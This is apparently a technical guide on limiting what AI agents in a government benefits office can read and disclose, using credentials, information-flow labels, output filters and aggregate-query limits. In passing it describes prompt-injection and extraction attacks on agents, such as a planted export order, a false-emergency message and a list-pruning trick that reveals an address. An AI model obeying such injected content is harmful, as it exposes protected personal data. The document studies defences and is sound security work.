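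Before each tool call, AC4A works out which permissions the call requires and blocks it if the user hasn't granted all of them. In a flight-booking demonstration, an agent with permission to read the user's calendar for June could not read July, add an event in June, or read the user's credit card. The benefits office could set permissions in a similar way, using a tree of cases, record types and fields.

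Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on this task and a game of noughts and crosses, but they don't measure how often it blocks too much or too little. They think its main weakness is that someone has to write and maintain the code that maps each tool call to the permissions it needs. Three other features would worry a government office. Permission for a branch covers anything that developers later add beneath it, so an old permission to read a case file would extend to a new treatment field. On web pages, any element that nobody has mapped stays visible. Permissions also last until the user removes them, whereas the office wants them to end with the task.

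Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, instead use the user's request to limit what the agent can do. A gateway turns the request into a certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action, the records involved and a short expiry time. The certificate works only for the user who made the request, and it can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. The gateway hides tools the request doesn't require, then checks the details of each proposed tool call. If a user asks for a summary of an attachment that contains an order to export every record, the gateway refuses the export because the order didn't come from the user.

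When Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates themselves and scripted the agent's actions, the gateway let nothing improper through in 74 attacks and ambiguous requests. They then had three open-weight models write the certificates and plan the actions, with these results:

| Trials with real models | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| 198 attacks or ambiguous requests | No improper action completed; 40 improper drafts accepted for human review |
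| 108 ordinary requests | None completed without review; 36 produced a draft for review; 67 failed because the model produced a faulty tool call |
| Time taken | The slowest 5% of runs took at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model |

A stricter check, applied afterwards to the recorded runs, would have stopped all 40 improper drafts but also reduced the useful ones from 36 to 15. The certificates were the weak point. In a separate test, the models correctly identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but correctly identified the records it should cover in only 18% to 58%. Stronger models would probably do better. A benefits office can avoid most of the problem by taking the case number from the case system, as in the credential above, instead of having a model infer it.

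The office should also be careful about relying on the review of drafts to prevent harm. A draft letter does no harm until someone approves it, but opening a tax record takes effect immediately, before anyone can review it.

### Letting a model choose the data

A list of permitted fields works for database columns but not for a four-page letter in which only one sentence is relevant. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses two models to handle such text. The first, the minimiser, reads the user's data and the task and selects the data the task needs. The second talks to the outside party and has access only to the selected data. The user states the task before the conversation starts, so the outside party can't influence the minimiser.

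The minimiser is designed to stop attacks that falsely claim the context has changed. An agent booking a restaurant table should not discuss its user's health, but an outsider might claim that aliens have invaded and that only the user's medical details can save the Earth. An ordinary agent running Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data before one such message and 45% after it. With the minimiser, the agent protected 97% under the same attack.

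The models are now more than two years old, and each test involved an invented profile and a single question, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But Lahjouji and Colaco still list the design among the methods for sharing only what a context permits. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) has the same aim of passing on only what the task needs, but replaces the model's judgement with a fixed procedure that searches for the smallest part of a structured record needed to answer the request.

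Bagdasarian and colleagues chose a model because written rules can't cover a growing number of contexts and types of data. That reasoning suits a personal assistant, which might book a table and apply for a mortgage on the same day. A benefits office has a short list of programmes and purposes, and a lawyer can approve the fields for each. The minimiser also has to read everything to choose, so it doesn't prevent excess inspection if the law counts a model's reading as inspection. The office could use one for long letters, after the database has limited its access to the right case.

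### When the scope is too narrow

Suppose the applicant lives with a partner whose earnings count towards her claim, but his payslips are in a file from his own earlier application. An agent limited to her file might report that she qualifies when she doesn't. A missing field can also make her lose a benefit she is owed. Both are cases of over-withholding, which is hard to notice because the answer looks complete. The agent's reply should list the records it used, and the program should notify the caseworker when it has refused a query.

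Most of these gaps need a permanent correction, such as a rule that links the files of people who claim together, but some are too urgent to wait for one. For example, an applicant might have no money for food until someone fixes an error in her claim, while her caseworker is off sick and the supervisor is unreachable. The office needs emergency access, which hospitals call "breaking the glass", for cases like this.

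The colleague would press a button in the case system, name the case and record his reason. The program would give him a new credential for that case alone, lasting perhaps an hour, and notify the supervisor at once. Someone would review the reason the next working day. The agent must not be able to press the button. Sharma and Grossman include a mode in which a model grants the agent whatever permissions it lacks, and they say that this is not secure. Lee and colleagues found that some models look up far more when a user claims to have approval, which is another reason to keep the request out of the conversation.

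Recording a reason does not give a caseworker legal authority to open a file. Covering for a sick colleague is plausibly part of his duties under section 6103, but curiosity is not, even if he words the reason well. The man the applicant is hiding from could also invent an emergency, and a review the next day would come too late for her. The button should therefore never release a protected address, and a second official should approve access to any file that contains one before it is opened.

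The office should count how often staff use the button. If each of the 100 caseworkers pressed it once a week, a reviewer would have 20 reasons to read every day and would soon stop reading them properly. A number that high would mean the ordinary scope is too narrow.

### Permission without need

A valid credential shows that the office allowed the access, but not that the caseworker needed it. If her neighbour is one of her 60 applicants, she can open his file out of curiosity and pass every check.

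The stated purpose may also be false. To compile her list for the savings leaflet, she could run the agent on each of her cases, select "eligibility" every time and note who has bank interest. That would take 60 credentials, all of them valid. The program could flag the unusual number of runs, but it could not detect what she did with the answers.

Scoping also does not prevent an agent from combining pieces of information it is allowed to read. In Lahjouji and Colaco's comparison of protections, access control does not address inferences, or disclosures that emerge only when several permitted answers are combined. For example, the agent that inferred from a man's bus fares that he was in treatment needed access only to his file.

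Database permissions also stop working once the data has left the database, because they govern access and not use, as *Consent verification monitoring* points out. In request A, the agent may read the $1,840 figure and draft letters, and its credential doesn't stop it from putting the figure in the letter to the landlord.

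## Tracking protected information while the agent works

To keep the $1,840 out of the landlord's letter, the surrounding program has to track where a figure came from even after it leaves the database. Information-flow control does this with labels, which are machine-readable tags that travel with a piece of data and record its source, the law that covers it and its permitted uses. The program attaches a label when data enters the system, computes a new one whenever the agent combines data, and checks it before allowing any tool call or message.

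Computer scientists have studied this method since the 1970s. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* explains that it suits agents because harm can come from what influenced an action, even if the action's content looks harmless.

### Combining labels

The labels on the applicant's file might look like this:

| Item | Source | Who may receive it | Permitted purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
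| Earnings of $12,400 | The applicant | Caseworker, applicant, housing authority | Food assistance and other federal assistance |
| Bank interest of $1,840 | The IRS, under subsection (l)(7) | Caseworker, applicant | Food assistance: eligibility or amount |
| Confirmation that she attends treatment | The clinic, with her consent | Caseworker, applicant | Food assistance: eligibility |
| Home address | The applicant, under the state's secrecy rule | Applicant, one designated official | Contacting her |

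Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a simple rule for combining such labels. Anything derived from two items may go only to people who are allowed to read both. The office can treat purposes the same way, and it should keep every source. For the applicant's total income of $14,240, the rule works out as follows:

```
recipients = {caseworker, applicant, housing authority}
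             ∩ {caseworker, applicant}
           = {caseworker, applicant}

purposes   = {food assistance, other federal assistance}
             ∩ {food assistance}
           = {food assistance}

sources    = {applicant} ∪ {IRS}
           = {applicant, IRS}
```

If the agent tries to send the total to the housing authority in request C, the program blocks it because the authority is not on the combined list. The program doesn't have to detect that $14,240 includes $1,840. The rule can also exclude people who could read one of the items alone. A letter that contains both the interest and the home address may go only to the applicant, because the caseworker may not see the address and the designated official may not see the tax data.

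Costa and colleagues normally run the check just before a tool call and treat replies to the user as harmless, though their design allows earlier checks. A benefits office needs those earlier checks because showing an answer to the colleague in request B is already a disclosure, and so is sending a query that contains tax data to a vendor's model.

### Why the source matters

Section 6103 protects the $1,840 figure when it comes from the IRS, but not when the applicant reports the same amount and the office uses her figure instead. *Federal Tax Information (FTI)*, a page from a county benefits handbook, draws the same distinction for data from tax returns. In advice that Tax Notes published, IRS lawyers reasoned similarly that what a requester submits through an online portal for freedom-of-information requests becomes return information only once the IRS receives it.

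The IRS directs agencies to the November 2021 revision of Publication 1075, *Tax Information Security Guidelines For Federal, State and Local Agencies*, which separately defines information received from taxpayers or third parties. A draft 2026 revision keeps that definition and adds a section on AI, so the office should check the final wording before it chooses its labels.

Suppose the applicant sends in a bank statement that also shows $1,840 in interest. Her file then holds the same number twice, with different labels. The office can probably give the housing authority the figure from her bank statement, but not the one from the IRS. Neither a person nor a model can tell the two apart by looking at the digits, so the program has to record the source of each figure when it arrives and keep the source with the figure from then on.

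Staff can accidentally break this link. If a caseworker types "IRS shows $1,840 in interest" into the notes field, the database will record her as the source. The office could label everything in that field as tax data, which is safe but would restrict many harmless notes. A better solution is a button that inserts the figure and its label into the note.

### How labels spread

Labels are easy to combine when ordinary software adds two numbers, but a language model is harder to track because anything it writes after reading a labelled text may depend on that text. The cautious approach is to give all its later output the same label. If the agent reads the $1,840 and then drafts a letter asking the landlord to confirm the rent, the letter inherits the tax label and the program blocks it, even though it contains no tax data. After a few more records, the agent may be unable to write to anyone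 outside the office. Researchers call this label creep, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it label explosion.

An office can slow the spread of sensitive labels by dividing the work among several agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, without running a language model. They generated thousands of artificial tasks, marked some tool calls as sensitive, and counted the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced that share in every arrangement they tried, and so did adding agents. But in some arrangements, adding agents made the number of connections to monitor grow with the square of the number of agents.

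Direct connections between agents also limited the spread of labels. When a coordinating agent relayed every message, labels spread further because the coordinator picked up the label of everything it relayed. With five agents and tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, using a coordinator exposed about five percentage points more of the calls than the best possible arrangement. The benefits office could therefore give tax lookups to one agent and letters to another, and avoid routing whole files through a third.

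Labels still spread in the best arrangement, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't solve the problem. Their count of calls that run under a sensitive label only approximates lost work, since such a call may still be allowed.

### Planning without seeing the data

Another response is to keep the planning model from reading the records. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes Simon Willison's two-model pattern, in which the planning model can call tools but never receives untrusted data. A quarantined model with no tools reads that data instead.

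CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on this pattern. As Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain, the agent first writes its plan as code, which other software can analyse to see where data would go. For the caseworker's question and the landlord's letter, such a plan might be:

```
file   = read_case(credential.case)
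result = check_eligibility(file.own_statement, file.irs_interest)
show(caseworker, result)
draft_letter(landlord, "Please confirm the applicant's monthly rent.")
```

The model refers to the interest by a variable name, `file.irs_interest`, and never reads the amount. When the plan runs, ordinary software fetches the figure and applies the eligibility rules. The result has the tax label, and the caseworker is allowed to see it. The letter has no tax label because the model wrote it without reading any tax data. If the plan tried to send `file.own_statement + file.irs_interest` to the housing authority, the program would block it. The two copies of the $1,840 also stay separate because each has its own variable name.

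The separation doesn't provide confidentiality by itself. *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that CaMeL performs no checks on data flows unless someone supplies policies, so a lawyer still has to decide who may receive which information. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that methods based on variables can slow an agent down substantially.

A bigger drawback is that some tasks can't be planned without reading the documents involved. If a scanned letter mentions that the applicant has moved in with a partner, the agent should ask for the partner's payslips, but a planner that never reads the letter won't know to do so. How often this happens depends on the work. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In 5% of the office tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, the right steps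 depended on what the agent found along the way.

### Hiding only what would restrict the agent

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is less strict about what the planner may see. It tracks the label of everything the planner has read. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, but the planner reads everything else normally. The planner can also ask a quarantined model to extract something from a variable, or open the variable and accept its label.

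The planner can require the quarantined model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer, since one bit of untrusted data can hardly carry a hidden instruction. This makes sense against prompt injection but can fail to protect confidentiality. For example, the treatment rules protect the answer to "Is she in treatment?" even though it is only a yes or no. Quarantine also doesn't change a vendor's legal position, because a company that hosts the quarantined model still receives the record.

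Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against an agent with label checks. The checks alone achieved this, with or without hidden variables. The variables mattered for getting work done, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
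| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Label checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, label checks cut task completion from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Some of the remaining loss was intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. The model also caused some of it by confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons better, FIDES's lead over label checks alone doubled, so current models would probably lose less.

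These figures are weak evidence of how much work a benefits office would lose. In the experiments, FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted. An office would have to hide tax and treatment data that comes from trustworthy sources but is confidential.

FIDES blocks direct transfers of labelled data, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees which actions the agent takes may still learn something about that data. Suppose the agent writes to employers about the work requirements for every applicant except those who are exempt because they are in treatment. An employer who expects a letter and gets none could guess that the applicant is in treatment, even though he received no labelled text. Blocking such inferences completely would mean forbidding the agent to contact outsiders after it has read anything confidential.

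Some researchers instead try to identify which inputs an output actually depended on, and drop the labels that came from the others. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, a small model, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels but had misses in 3.9% of episodes. If that rate carried over to the office's 5,000 daily outputs, about 195 of them would be affected. Not all of those would go to the wrong person, but the rate is too high for a program to drop tax labels without a further check.

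### Releasing data through an approved step

Combining labels can only make them stricter, whereas the law sometimes lifts its protection. In request D, a total for a large district that can't identify anyone isn't return information, but under the combining rule it inherits the restrictions on every figure that went into it. An office therefore needs a release step, which removes a label under stated conditions. Here the condition might be a minimum number of people in each district, which would hold back the total that equals the applicant's own interest. (The office would still need legal authority to search the tax data in the first place.)

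Ordinary code can't tell whether a paragraph reveals something from a record. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that uses a model to make that judgement. Each record has a label naming its owner, based on facts such as an email's sender or a document's access list. A program outside the agent intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't already approved or barred, the program sends those records and the proposed text to a separate model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't receive the conversation, so an outsider has less chance of manipulating it.

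Shim and colleagues designed three attacks on agents that decide for themselves when a privacy rule applies. One asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, which looks like collaboration rather than a request for information. Another splits the request and the disclosure between email and a shared page. The third asks the agent to tidy a list by deleting the false entries. In the benefits office, the man looking for the applicant could send ten possible addresses and ask the agent to remove the outdated ones. The agent would then reveal her current address by leaving it on the list, even though it wrote nothing confidential.

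The three attacks extracted between 44% and 76% of the sensitive items from an agent whose instructions set out a strict procedure for checking identity and consent. FlowSeal reduced this to between 0.5% and 2.3%. It leaked at most 3.3% across all eight attacks in the study. It completed 72.4% of harmless requests, close to the best rival defence's 75.9%.

However, none of those harmless requests required sensitive information. When Shim and colleagues tested legitimate requests for protected records whose owner would consent if asked, FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of the disclosures, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. The rival defences completed between 61% and 86%. This is serious over-withholding for an office that has to show applicants their own figures and answer other agencies' lawful requests.

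FlowSeal comes with a proof that protected records can't reach an unauthorised recipient, but the proof assumes that the separate model never wrongly answers "safe". When the researchers replaced that model with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless requests. When they replaced it with a rule that let everything through, leakage under the shared-document attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%.

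Shim and colleagues also say that FIDES relies on the model to enforce its policies and is therefore open to their attacks. They didn't test FIDES, and their description seems wrong, since Costa and colleagues put its policy check in ordinary code.

The benefits office would have to change FlowSeal's release rule. FlowSeal lets the owner of a record approve a new recipient, but the applicant's consent may not be enough to release an IRS figure. For tax data, the release step should require that a provision of section 6103 authorize the disclosure, and a person should decide any case that the written rules don't settle.

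### Reasoning about the flow

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that no set of rules can cover every situation in which an assistant might share information. Before the assistant acts, the system has a model identify where each piece of data came from, why it was collected and whom it concerns, then predict what each recipient could infer from it. The system can remove details or make them less specific, block the action, or ask the user. A separate agent then carries out the approved plan.

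They tested it on 986 invented sequences of tasks involving email, calendars and notes. Each sequence had about six tasks, and one improper disclosure in any of them counted as a failure. The table shows results for four of the six models, without and then with PrivacyFlow:

| Model | Sequences with no violation | Average score for the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% to 75.1% | 97.0% to 94.2% |
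| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% to 81.7% | 84.6% to 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% to 75.3% | 92.2% to 76.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% to 69.8% | 90.2% to 71.6% |

The gains are large, but between 18% and 30% of these sequences still contained a violation. PrivacyFlow lists the data approved for sharing, but no code enforces the list. The planner can approve the wrong item, and the agent that carries out the plan can ignore the list. The system is also slow, taking nearly four times as long with Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.4 asked the user for a decision in 89% of steps, and a caseworker asked that often would soon approve requests without reading them.

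A benefits office needs such reasoning less when deciding who may receive a tax figure, because the statute specifies who may. PrivacyFlow could be more useful for catching disclosures that labels miss. In one of the paper's examples, the phrase "medical hardship" revealed too much because the recipient was a hospital that could look up the person's clinical records. Similar reasoning might catch the summary in which the agent infers a man's treatment from his bus fares. The office could run this reasoning after the label check and let it block messages or refer them to a person, but never approve a message that the label check refused.

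### What labels can enforce

Labels suit some statutory duties much better than others:

| Duty | What a label check can do | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send data only to permitted recipients | Compare each recipient with the list | Someone else is using the recipient's account |
| Treat IRS data differently from the applicant's own | Keep the source attached through copies and totals | Someone recorded the wrong source |
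| Use data only for the permitted purpose | Refuse a tool that serves another purpose | The caseworker declared a false purpose |
| Return or destroy tax data | Find labelled copies in logs and memory | A copy has lost its label |
| Let officials see only what they need | Very little | The label is the same whether or not the official needs the record |

For the savings leaflet, the office could register its mailing tool for outreach only. The program would then refuse to send that tool a list based on IRS interest figures. But the program couldn't stop the caseworker from reading the figures on her screen and addressing the envelopes by hand.

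Need is harder because it depends on the facts of the case, not the data's source or destination. Suppose the applicant's earnings alone put her over the income limit. The office can then decide her claim without the bank interest, and subsection (l)(7) allows it to use tax data only to the extent necessary. But the label would still let the agent fetch the interest figure, because the caseworker is a permitted recipient and eligibility is a permitted purpose. The office could write the plan so that the agent checks earnings first and requests the interest figure only if her eligibility still depends on it, but someone who knows the benefit rules has to work out that order.

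## Checking what the agent sends out

Labels fail when somebody records the wrong source or when the agent infers a fact that no label covers. An output filter can catch such mistakes by checking what the agent is about to send, then passing, editing or blocking it. The filter can't prevent an unlawful inspection, because the agent opens the records before it writes a draft.

The filter has to cover web searches and calls to outside tools as well as letters and emails. There are five main kinds, and most offices will need more than one:

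| Filter | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern matching | A Social Security number in the usual format | The treatment record, or a number written in words |
| Trained detector of personal data | Names and account numbers in varied wording | Facts that contain no identifier, such as an amount of interest |
| Comparison with the records just read | "$1,840", or the exact home address | Paraphrases, hints and most calculations |
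| A second model that has the rule | Some paraphrases and hints | Cases where the law differs from ordinary intuition |
| Approval by a person | Odd requests and unsuitable recipients | Details, once the person has a long queue |

### Small error rates

Suppose the agent produces 5,000 messages a day, and 2% of them, or 100, contain information the recipient isn't allowed to have. A filter that catches 98% of those 100 messages would miss 2 a day, or 500 in a 250-day year. If all 500 disclosed tax data through negligence, the minimum damages would be $500,000. If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of the other 4,900 messages, it would stop 49 lawful messages a day, some of which may tell people about food assistance they are owed.

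A second filter with the same error rates would help less than those rates suggest, because filters tend to fail on the same messages. A pattern matcher and a trained detector, for example, would both pass a letter that hints at treatment without naming it. If the two filters made unrelated mistakes, only 10 improper messages a year would get past both, though false alarms would double to about 98 a day. Reducing the number of improper drafts is safer. If access limits and labels cut them from 100 a day to 5, one filter would miss 25 a year.

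### Patterns and trained detectors

Pattern matching works well on identifiers with a fixed format. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested Presidio, an open-source tool that relies heavily on patterns and nearby context words, and Presidio found every Social Security number. A language model in the same test had the best overall score but missed 22.3% of people's names in unfamiliar data. An office could therefore use patterns for numbers and a model for names.

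Presidio did far worse in *REDACT* (2026), where it found only 7% of highly sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found just 2% of partial mentions, such as an incomplete number. It can also raise many false alarms in text full of numbers. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), about three-quarters of what one version flagged was not personal data. Benefits letters contain many amounts, dates and case numbers, so they may cause similar false alarms.

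Trained detectors learn from labelled examples and use the surrounding words as evidence. On legal and medical text, the detector in *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) found 72% and 68% of the personal details. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found nearly as many, but only about a quarter of the passages it flagged were correct. (These scores give no credit for marking half a name.)

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared detectors after adjusting each one so that, for any type of identifier, it raised false alarms on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. A limit this low suits an office with heavy traffic. Their own small detector found 92% of the Social Security numbers in one dataset and 99% in another, while NVIDIA's found 49% and 98%.

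These figures depend on what a dataset counts as personal data. Hsu and Berlin had relabelled both datasets so that each label required evidence in the text. The first dataset originally labelled "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that didn't mention a passport. Under the original labels, the same output from Hsu and Berlin's detector had a recall of 24% for Social Security numbers, down from 92%. An office should therefore test a detector on the office's own letters.

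The false-alarm rate of 0.1% also applies to each type of identifier separately. With all 12 types switched on, up to 1.2% of clean messages could trigger an alarm, or about 59 a day in the benefits office. None of the 12 types covers income amounts, home addresses or medical treatments, so the detector could work perfectly and still let the agent send the $1,840 figure to the housing authority.

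### Comparing the draft with the records

The surrounding program has a log of which records the agent opened, so it can search the draft for their contents. If a record contains the amount $1,840, the program should search for "$1,840", "1840.00" and the amount in words. It also needs a label showing each figure's source, to tell the IRS figure from the same amount in the applicant's bank statement.

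The program can also test simple calculations. If it adds each pair of figures the agent read, it will find that $12,400 plus $1,840 makes the $14,240 in the draft. Twenty figures form only 190 pairs, but if the program tries every combination, it will compute more than a million sums, and many of them will match a harmless number by chance.

Comparing a draft with the record is least effective when the draft reveals protected information without repeating the record. Staab and colleagues describe messages that leave out the protected fact but include enough context for the recipient to deduce it. A search for the exact figure would miss "She has a little under two thousand in other income."

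### The recipient and the purpose

Even a perfect detector of tax data could not decide whether to stop a message from its text alone. Suppose the draft contains the sentence "IRS records show that the applicant received $1,840 in bank interest." The right response depends on where the sentence is going and why:

| Recipient and purpose | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Her caseworker, to decide her claim | Pass |
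| The applicant, in a posted letter that explains the decision | Pass |
| The applicant, by ordinary email | Block, because the IRS draft guidance bars tax data from email outside the agency's network |
| Her caseworker, to choose whom to send a savings leaflet | Block |
| The housing authority | Block |

The program should take the recipient from the address field and replace a group address with its members. Staab and colleagues found that agents often leaked information by putting it in a calendar entry or group thread that too many people could read.

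Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, measured how much this context helps. They ran five agents on 389 tasks using working email, chat and calendar software filled with invented data. A separate checker running GPT-5.4 listed the information the agent read, using the five parts of contextual integrity. Before the agent sent anything, the checker passed each item, made it vaguer or blocked it. The researchers kept this procedure the same and changed the question the checker had to answer:

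| Protection | Tasks with a leak |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46.8% |
| A general privacy instruction to the agent, with no checker | 43.0% |
| Checker: does this identify someone other than the user? | 26.5% |
| Checker: does the task require this? | 19.7% |
| Checker: is this appropriate for this recipient and purpose? | 17.8% |

The messages remained almost as helpful on average. The last two questions gave similar results, so the main gain came from considering the task at all. Enforcement mattered even more. When the agents had the same three questions in their instructions but no checker, leaks fell only to about 41%. Model judges scored these results and no person checked their verdicts, so small differences in the table mean little.

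Most of the remaining leaks involved facts missing from the checker's list, which left out 29.5% of the protected facts that the agents had read. An office can avoid some of these gaps by having ordinary software list the database fields, but it would still need a model to list the facts in scanned letters.

The choice of checker also mattered more than the choice of agent. Two agents' leak rates differed by 22.7 percentage points without a checker, but by only 1.6 points with the same one. A weaker checker raised leak rates by 6 to 10 points. Wang and Zhang designed their checker to let messages through if it fails, and they warn against relying on it to stop an attacker. A benefits office should instead hold messages until the checker works again.

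### A second model that applies the law

Wang and Zhang's checker judged whether sharing was appropriate, but a government office needs one that judges whether it is lawful, and models are less reliable at that. In *Privacy Conductor*, the most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the labels on 87.8% of 214 information flows under HIPAA. But only 20 flows were prohibited, and the model labelled 11 of those as permitted.

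*Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) found that four general-purpose models judged about 90% to 92% of compliance cases correctly, but that their verdicts depended very little on the rule they had been given. They seem to have relied on a general sense of what is acceptable. That sense is a poor guide to section 6103, which forbids some disclosures that most people would accept. A checker's verdicts might hardly change if a lawyer corrected the rule in its instructions. The office can test for this by giving the checker a few cases twice, the second time with a rule that requires the opposite answer.

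Some checkers err in the other direction. *Remembering More, Risking More* examined 855 verdicts from its own model judge. The judge caught 61 of 62 confidentiality violations but also flagged 95 of the 793 replies that had none, often because it mistook ordinary professional work for a breach. These error rates would have very different effects on the benefits office's 100 improper and 4,900 proper messages a day:

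| Checker | Improper messages sent each day | Proper messages stopped each day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assumed filter (98% caught, 1% false alarms) | 2 | 49 |
| The judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* | About 2 | About 587 |
| GPT-5.4-mini in *Privacy Conductor* | At least 55 | Not known |

The last two rows come from small samples of cases unlike the office's letters, so they are rough illustrations. They still show why an office should ask for both error rates before it buys a checker, since a single accuracy figure can hide a high rate of either error.

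A checker may also have to judge how much detail is too much, and people disagree about that. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), two model judges matched human labels on the level of detail in 87% and 82% of 400 outputs, but the human annotators' judgements also varied. For tax data, the office can mostly avoid this question by using ordinary code to enforce the list of permitted recipients and the model to look for hints and paraphrases.

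### Approval by a person

A caseworker may notice things that no filter has been designed to detect, such as a landlord's letter from an address she doesn't recognise. But if each of the office's 5,000 daily outputs took a minute to check, the work would take 83 hours a day, or 50 minutes for each caseworker. It makes more sense to ask people to approve only messages to outsiders and those that a filter has stopped.

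With the assumed filter, staff would review 147 stopped messages a day, two-thirds of them stopped correctly. With the judge from *Remembering More, Risking More*, they would review about 685 a day, only one in seven of them stopped correctly, so they would probably start to skim.

The office also has to choose reviewers who may lawfully see the draft, because reading it counts as inspecting tax data. This rules out colleagues with no role in the case. The assigned caseworker is usually the right reviewer, but she is poorly placed to review her own improper requests, such as the one for the savings leaflet. A supervisor whose duties include reviewing such requests should handle those.

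The approval screen should show the recipient, the source of each figure and the rule that permits its release. A reviewer who sees only four pages of text with a button below may approve it without reading it carefully. Approval should apply only to the exact text and recipient shown, so that the agent can't change the letter afterwards.

### Redaction

A filter that finds a protected figure might black it out or replace it with something vaguer. Wang and Zhang's checker replaced 52% of the items it reviewed with vaguer versions. This can work for information that the office has discretion to share, but it doesn't remove the protection of section 6103. The IRS manual states that "redacting, masking, or truncating tax information does not change its nature."

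Suppose the filter changes the letter to the housing authority so that it reads "The IRS reports [redacted] in bank interest." The letter still discloses the nature and source of the applicant's income. Changing the amount to "less than $2,000" has the same problem. Removing her name may not help either, if the authority can identify her from the case number or the date. Under the manual, even the last four digits of a Social Security number are personal information. The filter should therefore remove the whole statement about tax data or block the letter.

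The IRS may soon apply this principle to AI explicitly. Its draft revision of Publication 1075 would require agencies to protect anything derived from an AI system's use of tax data, including web queries the system generates. Read literally, the draft might cover a letter to the landlord that mentions only the rent, if the agent had read the interest figure before writing it. A lawyer could argue that nothing in the letter derives from tax data. The office can avoid the dispute by having a model that has never received the figure write the letter.

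The exception is data in a statistical or other combined form that can't identify a taxpayer. The manager in request D wants such data, namely the total interest income for each district.

### Totals that reveal one household

It is doubtful that the office has legal authority to calculate these totals, but this example assumes for now that it does. In March, the agent reports that 12 households in a district had $9,300 in interest. The applicant then moves away. In April, the agent reports $7,460 for the remaining 11 households. Anyone who knows that she left can subtract the second total from the first to get her household's interest, $1,840.

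A filter that checks each message separately would pass both reports, since neither contains her name or her figure. To catch the disclosure, it would need a record of what the manager had already received. Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, propose a check that keeps this record for every recipient and also considers where the information will go next. In 144 invented cases, it cut unauthorised disclosures by 86% to 94% compared with a check that used only the record. That result supports looking ahead, but it doesn't measure how much the record helps. The record covers only the channels the program monitors, so it would miss a March report that the manager got from a colleague.

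The IRS's older safeguard is a minimum number of people behind each figure. IRS's *Chief Counsel Advice 201608013* (2016) explains that grouped data must cover at least three taxpayers to count as statistical, and that three may not be enough to hide who they are. The IRS sets higher limits for agencies in Publication 1075, and the draft revision keeps them:

| Table | Minimum for each figure |
| --- | --- |
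| Any table released outside the agency | 3 returns, or 5 for corporations |
| Prepared at state level | 10 returns |
| Areas below the state, such as counties | 20 returns |
| ZIP codes | 20 returns, in an area with at least 100 |

If each household filed one return, the totals for 12 and 11 households would both fall below the minimum of 20 returns, and the office could not release them. The manager works inside the agency, but according to the draft, tables below the minimum still need the protections for tax data. The office should therefore apply the same limits to anyone who has no authority to see the individual figures.

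A minimum group size does not stop a reader from subtracting one total from another. Suppose the district had 25 households with $19,375 in March and 24 with $17,535 in April. Both totals meet the minimum, and the difference is still $1,840. The program also needs limits on queries. It could refuse any total whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than 20 households, or produce one fixed table a year and answer no other questions about totals. It must also hide a second district's figure whenever it hides one, or a reader could work out the missing figure from the statewide total.

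These limits become hard to manage when people can ask about any group. The program has to compare each new question with combinations of all the earlier answers, including answers to other people. An agent makes this worse because it can turn one vague request into hundreds of precise queries.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy deals with subtraction by adding random noise to every answer. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the chance of getting a particular result. For every possible set of answers, and with the two sides either way round:

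```
Pr(answer with her record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(answer without her record)
```

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 1, her record can make an answer at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

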